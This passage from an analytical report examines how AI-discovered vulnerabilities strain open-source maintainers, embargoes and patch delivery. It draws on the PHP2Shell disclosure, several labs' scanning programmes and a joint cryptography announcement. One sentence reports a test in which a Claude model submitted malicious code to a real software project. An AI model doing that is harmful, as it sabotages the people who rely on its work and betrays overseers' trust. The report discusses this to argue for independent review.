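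The trial left out lower-rated findings, including all 45 of curl's. Stenberg reports that the model rated one of these medium and 44 low. The curl team agreed that 41 (91%) described real faults but accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. The encryption library wolfSSL had similar results. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes wolfSSL developer Todd Ouska as saying that 72 of the 74 reports were valid and five (7%) became CVEs. A project that joins can probably expect nearly every report to describe a real fault and about one in ten to be a vulnerability.

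This also explains a disagreement about the service. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions Anthropic's true-positive rate, citing an early count in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. But that rate measures whether a bug is real, and most of the rejected reports described real bugs. Stenberg calls the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

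VulnCheck's other complaint, that Anthropic has shifted the work of checking to maintainers, is correct. Cornelißen agrees and adds that the service helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* confirms that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. Libpicture would not qualify in practice, however many programs depend on it. Its maintainer would have to wait for one of Anthropic's reviewers to get to the backlog.

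However, this may be a sensible way to divide the work. A team with its own security staff can check a report quickly, especially one with a working demonstration. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation calling such a report "basically job done for an engineer". Every finding OpenSSL checks itself leaves Anthropic's reviewers more time for projects like libpicture. Small projects benefit only if Anthropic uses that time for them, and its published figures don't show whether it does.

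### Patches through OSS-Fuzz and the MDASH pilot

Google attaches CodeMender's patches to the bug reports that OSS-Fuzz sends. According to Kilian and Ingram, the patches cover memory errors in C and C++ projects, and projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz get them without changing anything. Those projects agreed to receive bug reports, many of them years before Google could offer AI-written patches. Google treats that agreement as covering the patches too, unless the project changes its settings or has rules that restrict AI code.

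An opt-out is easier to justify here than it would be for a new stream of reports. The maintainer would have received the crash report anyway and can ignore the patch. Fuzzing also produces almost no false positives, so even when the patch is bad, the bug it tries to fix is usually real. Without an acceptance rate from Google, though, it isn't clear how much time the patches save.

The MDASH pilot put more human work into each report. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the process. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the rest by hand and worked out a solution for each before reporting it privately.

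This reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, or about 16 per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases. The 56% fix rate is far above Anthropic's 12%, but six projects that already receive GitHub funding are a small and favourable sample.

The researchers spent an average of about two days per project checking findings by hand. That works out to between one and seven hours for each report they sent, depending on whether the two days were one researcher's time or all seven's. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports with proposed solutions made the work much more efficient. If the researchers had sent the thousands of raw findings instead, six small teams would have had to sort them all.

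### Tools in the maintainers' hands

A lab can avoid some of these problems by letting the project run the model. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation's security and tooling teams used Claude Mythos 5, through Project Glasswing, to scan 230 of the foundation's repositories in three days (*Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 2026). People who run their own scans can choose when to start and which code to examine. They also know which inputs come from strangers, which an outside model often gets wrong.

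Apache has teams to handle bug reports, while libpicture has one person. A free subscription would help that person find more bugs but wouldn't provide more time to fix them. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI gives maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, credits for its models and possible access to its scanning tool, in addition to a week of an engineer's work. Trail of Bits has also built systems that projects can use to remove duplicate reports and sort incoming ones.

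A lab can help by writing down what the software is supposed to withstand. Trail of Bits found that, without guidance, models tended to rate everything as critical. The security documentation of pyca, a Python cryptography project, sharply reduced false positives in findings about its code. For libpicture, a page might explain that image files can come from anyone but that the test program only ever opens the maintainer's own files. An engineer could draft that page in an afternoon for the maintainer to correct, and it would improve reports from everyone who uses a model to scan the library.

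### When a project refuses AI contributions

Projects have different rules about AI-written code. OpenSSL (2026) allows it, but anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution must sign an updated contributor agreement and declare the AI use in the note attached to each change. A lab can easily comply with that, but a project that bans AI-written code outright, as Zig does, won't accept it even if the lab discloses the AI use.

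If libpicture had a ban like Zig's, the lab could still report the overflow, because a rule against AI-written code doesn't normally bar reports of flaws. An engineer at the lab could reproduce the crash, write a short report by hand, say that a model found the flaw and leave out the patch. If the maintainer wanted advice, the engineer could explain that the size check belongs in the routine that copies the picture data. The aiohttp maintainers needed only a good report to write their own fixes, though a volunteer working alone would probably take longer.

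The lab shouldn't pass off a model's patch as an engineer's work, even to fix a serious flaw quickly. The maintainer may have refused AI code for legal or ethical reasons unrelated to whether it works. If the deception were discovered, other projects would have reason to distrust the lab's honest contributions.

Labs face a harder decision when a project refuses the report itself. The project might reject anything found with AI or stop taking reports for a while, as curl did in July. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in that field and that the foundation wanted to show them it was fine to take a break. Express, one of the six projects in the MDASH pilot, publicly joined the pause, so a project that welcomes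 help may reasonably decline it a month later.

Volunteer maintainers don't owe the lab their free time, but libpicture's users never agreed to stay exposed to a flaw that exists whether or not the maintainer reads the report. In most cases, the severity of the flaw should determine whether the lab sends the report. Handling one carefully checked report might take the maintainer a day, while an overflow that lets strangers take over servers could do far more damage. The lab should therefore report such an overflow once, through whatever emergency contact the project has, and hold back reports of minor flaws. The OpenJS Foundation kept watching for emergencies during its break and had none.

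If the maintainer still declines, the lab has no right to force a change on the project. It can patch its own copy and offer the patch to the distributors that package libpicture, some of which may not object to AI-written code. This would protect some users and leave the maintainer in charge of the original, but the lab and the distributors would have to maintain the patch themselves.

### Who vouches for the patch

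A maintainer who merges a patch has to support that code, often for years after the contributor has moved on, and so needs to know who has checked it. In Patch the Planet, a security engineer has reviewed the finding and can answer questions about the fix. OSS Scanner doesn't provide anyone to do this. According to Cornelißen, its terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, include a warning that a patch may be incomplete or break something, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000.

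Anthropic is stricter elsewhere. Its *Claude Security* promises business customers that nothing ships without their approval, and The Next Web (2026) reports that a person must approve every patch under a scanning offer Anthropic announced in August. OSS Scanner also leaves the decision to a person, but that person is often a volunteer who didn't build the model and may have dozens of other reports to read.

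Most bad patches will be accidental, but in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. This is a reason for people independent of the model and its developer to review the code it writes.

Labs could try to save human effort by having a model check its own patches. How well this works depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a model's patches are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of wrong patches, whatever the cause of the mistake, would let ten through. But if 60 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it would miss all 60 and about four of the other 40, letting 64 through. A second check may therefore add much less than its success rate suggests.

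In the libpicture example, one faulty patch assumed that every pixel takes three bytes. A fresh copy of the same model wouldn't have seen the first copy's reasoning, but it might easily make the same assumption because it was trained on the same data. It could then approve the patch and write a test that uses only ordinary photographs. A model from another company might do better, though both companies probably trained on much of the same public code.

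The agents that check OSS Scanner's findings passed the curl report whose suggested change would have created a vulnerability, and the curl team caught it. One case in 45 doesn't establish a rate, but a maintainer in a hurry could merge a change like that. Trail of Bits is cautious for similar reasons. In one of its systems, two AI judges check each finding for false positives, and an engineer still confirms the result by hand.

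The best automatic checks don't rely on a model's judgment. One is to rerun the input that caused the crash and see whether the patched program still crashes. Another is differential testing, which gives the same input to two programs that should behave alike and looks for differences. Trail of Bits had OpenAI's coding agent Codex do this with several cryptography libraries, which exposed several problems. A lab could open thousands of varied pictures with both the patched libpicture and an unrelated image library. If only libpicture rejected the transparent ones, an engineer would know to look at the patch again. This test would miss a mistake that both libraries share or a flaw that none of the pictures triggers.

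A lab that sends a patch could include a list of the tests it ran, the model that wrote the code and the name of the engineer who reviewed it. The maintainer of an image library, for example, could then spend their limited time on whatever the lab hadn't checked, such as old file formats that only a few users still need.

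## Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is out

While the maintainer of libpicture reviews the lab's patch, the overflow is still in every copy of the library. Premise 5 is that attackers won't learn about it before a fix is available. Coordinated disclosure makes three assumptions about this period:

1. Few people know about the flaw.
2. Those who know can prepare a fix without attracting attention.
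3. Publishing the fix doesn't immediately give attackers a working attack.

These were reasonable when finding a serious flaw could take an expert weeks. AI has weakened all three.

### How AI strains each assumption

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in 2026 that the kernel's security team had begun to get duplicate reports every day, with different people using different tools to find the same bug. If two researchers can find a flaw at about the same time, an attacker can too, and won't tell the maintainer.

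The risk grows quickly with the number of teams looking. Suppose, for illustration, that each team scanning libpicture has a 2% chance of finding the overflow within 90 days, independently of the others. With five teams, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 100 teams, it is 87%. A 30-day embargo would cut that to about 49%, but would leave the maintainer a third of the time to fix the flaw. The chance is probably higher if the lab found the flaw with a model it sells, because its customers can run the same model on the same code.

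The second assumption has always fit open-source projects poorly, because they do most of their work in public. If libpicture's maintainer changes the routine that copies picture data, adds an oddly shaped test photograph and announces an unscheduled release, anyone can see all three. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues like these into working exploits (code that uses the flaw to attack a system). He concludes that embargoes protect less than they used to and that projects need to patch and release faster.

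The third assumption fails when attackers can quickly work backwards from the fix. Anyone who reads libpicture's new size check can tell that the old version didn't check the size. Experts could always exploit that kind of information, but it took them time. Volker Dusch, a security engineer who works with the PHP Foundation, says in an interview that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

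A lab can patch its own servers during the embargo, because outsiders can't normally read the programs running there. It would have to leave the patch out of any desktop application it distributes, because an attacker could compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. Premise 5 therefore matters less to the lab than to libpicture's other users, who don't know they need a patch.

### A known flaw in PHP

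The most thoroughly documented test of premise 5 is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, and that the flaws affected every version from the last decade.

In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for an outside audit of PHP, which took the security firm Quarkslab two months. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget limited the audit to the most critical code. While PHP's developers were fixing one of the problems the audit found, a core developer noticed another, in the way PHP manages memory. Someone suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody found a way that worked, and the developers turned to clearer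 problems.

PHP's security team also couldn't agree on a repair, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). One option would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work on the fix stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed it on the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

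### Ten weeks of preparation

In August 2026, the security firm Calif was auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. It asked Dusch for an urgent meeting and showed that it could break into a test copy of PHP. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) dates Calif's report to 11 August. From that day, fixing the problem was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation.

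Accounts of who found what differ slightly. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, writes that Calif found one of the flaws using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both. Greig adds that OpenAI and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits, and that Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery. Some of these groups were working in the same programme, so not all of the discoveries count as independent, but Wiz's does and is a good example of what Tarreau described.

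The developers had to find every place in PHP where the faulty pattern occurred, because missing one would have required another emergency release. They also needed help from many outsiders. PHP publishes only source code, so distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat needed time to prepare packages. The security team also helped adapt the fix for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block attacks on sites that hadn't updated.

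Close to 100 vendors eventually took part, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. Each one could protect many users but could also leak the secret. If every vendor had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A coalition this large can't count on keeping a secret for long, even if nearly every member is careful.

### How the secret came out

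The Foundation planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Chainguard, which supplies secured builds of open-source software, was among the vendors preparing for the release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, later gave his account publicly, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) compares it with the Foundation's. The timeline combines these two accounts with what Amazon saw on its decoy servers, which are set up to attract and record attacks.

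| When (times in UTC) | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night | Chainguard |
| 17 October | Someone tries to use the flaws against an Amazon decoy | Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on forums and social media | PHP Foundation |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, then deletes it | PHP Foundation |
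| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attempts begin to reach Amazon's decoys | Amazon |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes builds that contain the fix | PHP Foundation |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day early | PHP Foundation |

One of the people who posted the CVE numbers was a Hacker News user. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes the user's apology. The user had wanted to warn others who follow PHP's release schedule and didn't know about the embargo.

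That leak contained no technical details, and its release time and severity score were wrong. But anyone with a capable model could learn from it that PHP had a critical flaw worth looking for. The Foundation couldn't publish the fix immediately, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to update. Hundreds of sites went offline instead, including some belonging to French public bodies and the University of Vienna. Copies of Calif's video then spread, and the Foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

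### Chainguard's defence

The Foundation accuses Chainguard of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties". Chainguard had received the patch early so that its users could update as soon as it was released. It published fixed builds more than six hours before everyone else, which let attackers study the fix before most users could get it.

Lorenc apologised for the stress he had caused but defended the decision. He said Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, a lot of information was already public, and other security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He said disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that situation. He also said that he had notified the group straight away and that anyone could download the builds, not just Chainguard's customers.

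Adermann replied that nobody had confirmed any exploits, that the vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", and that Chainguard had acted without contacting the PHP team. Barnes agrees with Adermann, arguing that if probing justified ending an embargo, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing.

This goes a little too far, since attempts to exploit one particular secret flaw are more worrying than the usual background of attacks. Still, Amazon's evidence fits Adermann's description better than Lorenc's, because Amazon recorded attempts but couldn't tell whether they would have worked on a real server.

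Lorenc's first reason is harder to dismiss. Chainguard used its own tools and a frontier model, with a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP, and found the flaw within hours. The researcher had given Chainguard a valuable hint by saying which software to look at, but everyone had that hint by the afternoon of 20 October.

The early builds protected people who installed them and left everyone else more exposed for about six hours. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that nobody had tied the attacks to a confirmed break-in by the evening of 22 October. There is therefore no good evidence that Chainguard's decision caused or prevented serious harm. Its worst effect may be on the next embargo, if other vendors decide they can't risk waiting for a competitor.

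### What attackers did with the flaws

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the end of the day. Very few seem to have succeeded. One company protects more than five million sites that run WordPress, a publishing system written in PHP. It blocked over 74,000 attempts and found no confirmed break-ins.

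SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Trail of Bits said it had an exploit that worked reliably on ordinary servers, but it hadn't released it.

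Reports of victims followed within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes at least six successful attacks seen by the security firm GreyNoise. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to take over firewalls. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that this campaign used AI and hit about two dozen targets, including sites linked to the US government.

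These victims became known only after the fixes were public, so they are better evidence of how slowly people update than of how well the embargo worked. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) concludes that the embargo largely held and probably protected many servers, but also that "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit.

That seems about right, since a large group kept the technical details out of public view for ten weeks and the biggest hosts had time to prepare. But an attacker tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the public leak, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. Someone in the coalition may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. The difference matters for the next embargo because a smaller coalition would reduce the risk of a leak but not the risk of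 independent discovery.

### What AI changed in the PHP case

AI did not cause most of the mistakes. The flaws had been in PHP for more than ten years, and its developers had known about one of them for two years. They had not fixed it because they had too few people and no good way to choose between imperfect repairs. People, not AI, posted the CVE numbers and the video. PHP would have needed help from dozens of distributors even without AI.

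AI made an old, theoretical problem urgent. Experts who knew about the bug in 2024 couldn't find a way to exploit it, but in 2026 Calif found one with a model's help, and several other groups found the same flaws. AI also made small leaks more dangerous. Two CVE numbers without details would once have given most attackers little to work with, but Chainguard's experience suggests that the program's name can now be enough.

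OpenAI still had good reason to audit PHP. Attackers could have used a similar model to find the same bug, and the audit gave defenders ten weeks they might not otherwise have had.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI had expected disclosure to become more important. In OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it gave the growing abilities of AI systems as its reason for adopting a policy on reporting other people's flaws. After the PHP release, it proposed a more detailed process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz describes its five stages:

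1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that can protect many others get a head start. Distributors adapt the fix, hosts test temporary protections and security companies write firewall rules.
3. The group brings in governments. In the PHP case, these included the White House and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
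4. Once the fix and the release plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people install the fix.

Under this plan, an organisation is told about a flaw early if it protects others, needs time to act and can keep the flaw secret. It gets only the information it needs for its job, and the maintainers have the final say. The group reconsiders its timetable if the flaw leaks, if a public patch reveals it or if attackers start using it.

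The first stage addresses the real risk that attackers will use models to study the patch. Defenders should study it the same way before they publish it. Telling people in stages also shortens how long the largest group must keep the secret.

However, the plan might not have prevented the dispute with Chainguard. Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether attackers were already using the flaws, and such attacks are one of the events that would reopen the timetable. A coalition could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what evidence counts, who judges it and how members must announce an early release. OpenAI's list of open questions includes how long embargoes should last and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks.

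OpenAI says it is already working on several other significant vulnerabilities and that such findings will increase sharply in the coming months. A process that occupied PHP's best developers and nearly 100 vendors for weeks may be hard to run for several flaws at once. Lorenc says Chainguard already deals with hundreds of disclosures a day.

### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) had announced a more permanent arrangement in June called Akrites, a joint effort by technology companies, banks and security firms to fix flaws in critical open-source software before attackers use them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among its founding members. Akrites has a shared response team and a single disclosure process, so a maintainer can deal with one known partner instead of many companies that may send the same report or conflicting patches. The fixes go back to the original project on the maintainer's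 terms. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as its "maintainer of last resort".

A team shared between labs is a sensible response to simultaneous discovery. If Anthropic and OpenAI both find the overflow in libpicture, the team can recognise the duplicate, send one report and treat the coincidence as a warning that attackers may find the flaw too. If the labs worked separately, each might believe that nobody else knew about it.

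A shared team also creates a new risk, because anyone who broke into its systems or bribed its staff could learn about many unfixed flaws at once. Akrites promises to put confidentiality first, but its records become more valuable to attackers as more companies use it.

Membership doesn't guarantee restraint either. Chainguard was a founding member, and in the June announcement Lorenc praised "one coordinated way to fix vulnerabilities upstream" that would keep maintainers in control. Four months later, he published the PHP fix without the maintainers' agreement. A scheme like this is worth joining only if it penalizes members who break an embargo, for example by denying them early access to the next flaw.

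### Handling minor flaws in the open

In October, curl began handling its less serious vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg mainly wanted to spread the work, but the change also makes sense when many people find the same flaws.

An embargo has drawbacks even when nobody breaks it. Only a few trusted people can write and review the fix, and researchers who can't see that a flaw is already known will keep reporting it. For a minor flaw, the benefit of secrecy may be too small to justify these drawbacks. For example, an attacker would probably have gained very little from reading about the five low-severity vulnerabilities in Anthropic's November batch for curl.

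The danger is that the team may misjudge a flaw. In 2024, PHP's developers knew of no way to exploit the memory bug. If they had discussed it publicly as a minor problem, attackers could have worked on it for two years. But outsiders might have helped choose a repair, and the bug might have been fixed long before GPT-5.6 Sol existed. An attacker can also combine a minor flaw with another, as Dream's suspected Chinese group did with the flaws in PHP and Linux.

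Handling a flaw openly is therefore safest when the project can fix it within days, because attackers then have little time to discover that it is worse than it looks. Before publishing the flaw, the project could also have a capable model spend an hour trying to exploit it. A lab that reports minor bugs in libpicture could run that test itself and give the maintainer the result.

### A flaw that no project can patch

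In a harder case, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before announcing the findings. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

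The two companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate threat, but confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

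Libpicture's maintainer can correct its overflow because the mistake is in one program. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every program that correctly follows the standard, and no maintainer can repair it. Everyone has to switch to another algorithm, which means changing browsers, servers, payment systems and the chips inside some devices, and both sides of a connection have to support the new algorithm.

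Defenders can't prepare that change quietly. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards. Anyone who read this could guess that something had happened. The labs can't hide the problem from people who need to act on it, so they are trying to keep only the method secret.

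In OpenAI's five stages, maintainers hear first and governments third. The order was different here, and there is a good argument for that. An algorithm has no maintainer in the usual sense, and the US government sets many of the standards that the rest of the world uses. But the NSA also breaks other countries' encryption, so it could benefit from a weakness it is helping others protect against. Britain's agency learned of the discovery from the US. Governments with worse relations with Washington may have had no warning, although their citizens use much of the same cryptography.

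The secret may also be hard to keep. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and outsiders can't tell whether they found the same ones without knowing the names of the algorithms. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a request to pause the work except for a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, though the labs said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

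Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. They have large engineering teams and knew about the weaknesses before almost everyone else. A hospital with 15-year-old equipment will need much longer to switch, and until it does, it will depend on the method staying secret.

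## How a fix travels from the project to its users

Premise 6 is that a fix reaches the people who run the software before attackers can use the flaw. A fix for libpicture passes through five stages, all of which people call "patched". In the invented timetable below, the last user is a hospital whose scan viewer uses the image toolkit.

| Stage | What happens | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Patched upstream | The maintainer merges the new size check into the official code | 0 |
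| Released | The maintainer publishes a new version of libpicture | 5 |
| Packaged | Distributors add the new version, or just the size check, to their operating systems | 9 |
| Adopted | The toolkit team and then the maker of the viewing program publish versions with the fix | 40 |
| Installed | The hospital updates the viewing program during its monthly maintenance | 65 |

The distributor's package protects programs that use the operating system's copy of libpicture. The hospital's viewing program has its own copy, so the hospital has to wait for the toolkit team and the program's maker to pass on the fix. Attackers can learn about the bug by reading the size check on day 0, which gives them 65 days to use it against the hospital.

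Most published counts cover only the early stages of this sequence. Anthropic's count of patched findings covers only the first two. In Microsoft and GitHub's pilot, only about a quarter of the fixes had reached a release by mid-November.

### Where a fix can stop

If libpicture's maintainer has abandoned the project, nobody can merge the patch. Someone else can start a fork, and Stack Overflow's *Keeping the lights on for open source* (2026) describes how Chainguard does this for widely used projects whose owners have archived them. But the toolkit team has to hear about the fork, trust it and switch to it. Until then, its update tools will keep listing the old libpicture as the latest version.

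Many programs also pin their dependencies, meaning that they specify an exact version of each one and don't update to newer versions automatically. This is a sensible defence against malicious releases, and OpenAI adopted it after the Axios attack. But pinning also keeps out fixes until someone changes the version number. A 2024 report by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, found that in 95% of the cases where someone used a vulnerable component, a fixed version already existed (cited in InfoQ, 2026).

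Some of these users have no way of knowing that they need to update. A maintainer may unknowingly remove a flaw while rewriting a function. If a model later finds the flaw in an old version, the newest version is already safe, and often nobody requests a CVE number. Most scanning tools look for CVE numbers, so they don't warn people who still run the old version about the flaw. According to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, a large share of the flaws the company handles are of this kind. Chainguard publishes its own machine-readable records of them, which other companies' scanners can use.

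Copied code causes a similar problem. In late 2021, a critical flaw in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program does, affected a huge number of products. Many of these products contained copies of Log4j that developers had packed inside other files, sometimes under different names. In Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses*, Lorenc recalls security teams searching for these copies by hand, then repeating the work when the first patch proved incomplete.

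Finally, the owner of a device may be unable to install a fix. If libpicture is inside the hospital's scanner, only the manufacturer can update it, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting that model or gone out of business. In that case, the hospital can disconnect the scanner from the network, filter the data that reaches it or replace it.

### How long users take, and how quickly attackers move

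The best recent figures on updating come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median probably excludes flaws that organisations never finished fixing, and so understates how long fixes take.

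These organisations may not have become lazier. The median number of catalogued flaws that each had to fix had been 11, and Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the increase at roughly 50%. Since 38% of 11 is about 4.2 and 26% of 16.5 is about 4.3, a typical organisation seems to have fixed about as many flaws as before while the number it faced kept growing. (This is a rough calculation, because it applies an overall percentage to a median.)

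The security company Qualys supplied the patching data, more than a billion records spanning four years of reports (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys sells software for managing vulnerabilities, so the organisations in its records probably patch more diligently than most. The catalogue also includes many commercial products, and a flaw in an open-source library could take more or less time to fix.

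Attackers move faster than fixes reach users. Lorenc writes that Chainguard has turned a published advisory into a working exploit in under an hour, without any public example to copy. He also cites an estimate that, for flaws exploited in 2025, attacks began an average of seven days before the patch was public. That average used to be more than 60 days after the patch.

A few extreme cases can make the average negative even if most patches come before the attacks. If attackers start using nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is minus seven days. Lorenc himself cites a figure from the security firm CrowdStrike that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws before public disclosure. For the other 58%, a user who updated immediately could have been safe. Both figures leave out flaws that nobody has ever exploited, which are the great majority.

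Even so, a median of 43 days is far too slow when an attacker may need only an hour, so premise 6 is false for many users.

### When publishing a fix leaves users worse off

Publishing a fix leaves users who are slow to update worse off for a time if attackers learn from the fix how to exploit the flaw before those users install the update, and if the attackers would not soon have found the flaw on their own.

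Suppose attackers have a working exploit one day after the libpicture patch appears, and the hospital installs the update on day 65. If attackers would otherwise have found the overflow on day 200, publishing the patch exposes the hospital for 64 days when it would have been safe. Without the patch, though, the hospital would have been exposed from day 200 onwards, with no fix to install. If attackers would have found the overflow on day 20, publishing adds only 19 days of exposure, and the update ends the exposure on day 65.

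The owner of a scanner that can't be updated fares worst, because publishing exposes the scanner from day 1 instead of day 200 and the owner gains only a warning.

AI affects both parts of this condition. It speeds up exploits, which makes publishing more dangerous for users who update slowly, and it speeds up independent discovery, which makes secrecy less useful. A lab can't know when attackers would have found a flaw without help, but it can guess. If its own model found the overflow with a simple prompt, and similar models are on sale, attackers would probably have found it soon.

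Some protection doesn't depend on users updating. A company that filters traffic for a hospital's website can block files that match the attack, as Cloudflare did for PHP. Filtering works best for flaws that attackers reach over a network in a recognisable way. It won't stop someone from bringing a damaged image into the hospital on a memory stick.

### What a surge of fixes does downstream

CNCF expects the large number of flaws found by AI to strain the systems that companies use to release, upgrade and certify software. Each fix can lead to several releases, because when libpicture publishes a new version, the toolkit team must publish one too, and then so must the makers of programs that use the toolkit.

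If a company's product contains 300 open-source packages and each has one security release a year, the company has nearly six releases to install every week. If the number of releases doubles, a company that updates once a month will have to install about 50 at a time. If the product then fails a test, its engineers must work out which of the 50 releases caused the failure.

Red Hat's *Lightwell* lists reasons besides testing why companies put off upgrades, including certification, promises to customers and fixed release windows. Red Hat sells a way around these problems, so it has an interest in emphasizing them, but they are familiar. For example, a bank can't restart its payment system every time a new version of an image library comes out.

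Users don't necessarily need 50 upgrades to get 50 fixes, because a maintainer can release several together. If libpicture's maintainer puts nine fixes into one release, the toolkit team tests and installs one new version. A lab could therefore help people downstream by asking the maintainer to release the overflow fix immediately and the minor fixes together later. But attackers can read each minor fix in the public code while it waits for a release.

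CNCF recommends using tools that check whether a program ever runs the vulnerable code, and staying on recent versions. Upgrading from last month's version of libpicture changes little, so it is less likely to break something than upgrading from a five-year-old version. This is good advice, but a company already five years behind has to make one large, risky upgrade before it can benefit.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

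The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies responsible for flaws in the open-source code inside their products. Its reporting duties for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026, but most of the law applies from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer here is anyone who supplies software or connected devices in the EU under their own name as part of a business. The law excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it doesn't cover the hospital's scanner and normally wouldn't cover its viewing program.

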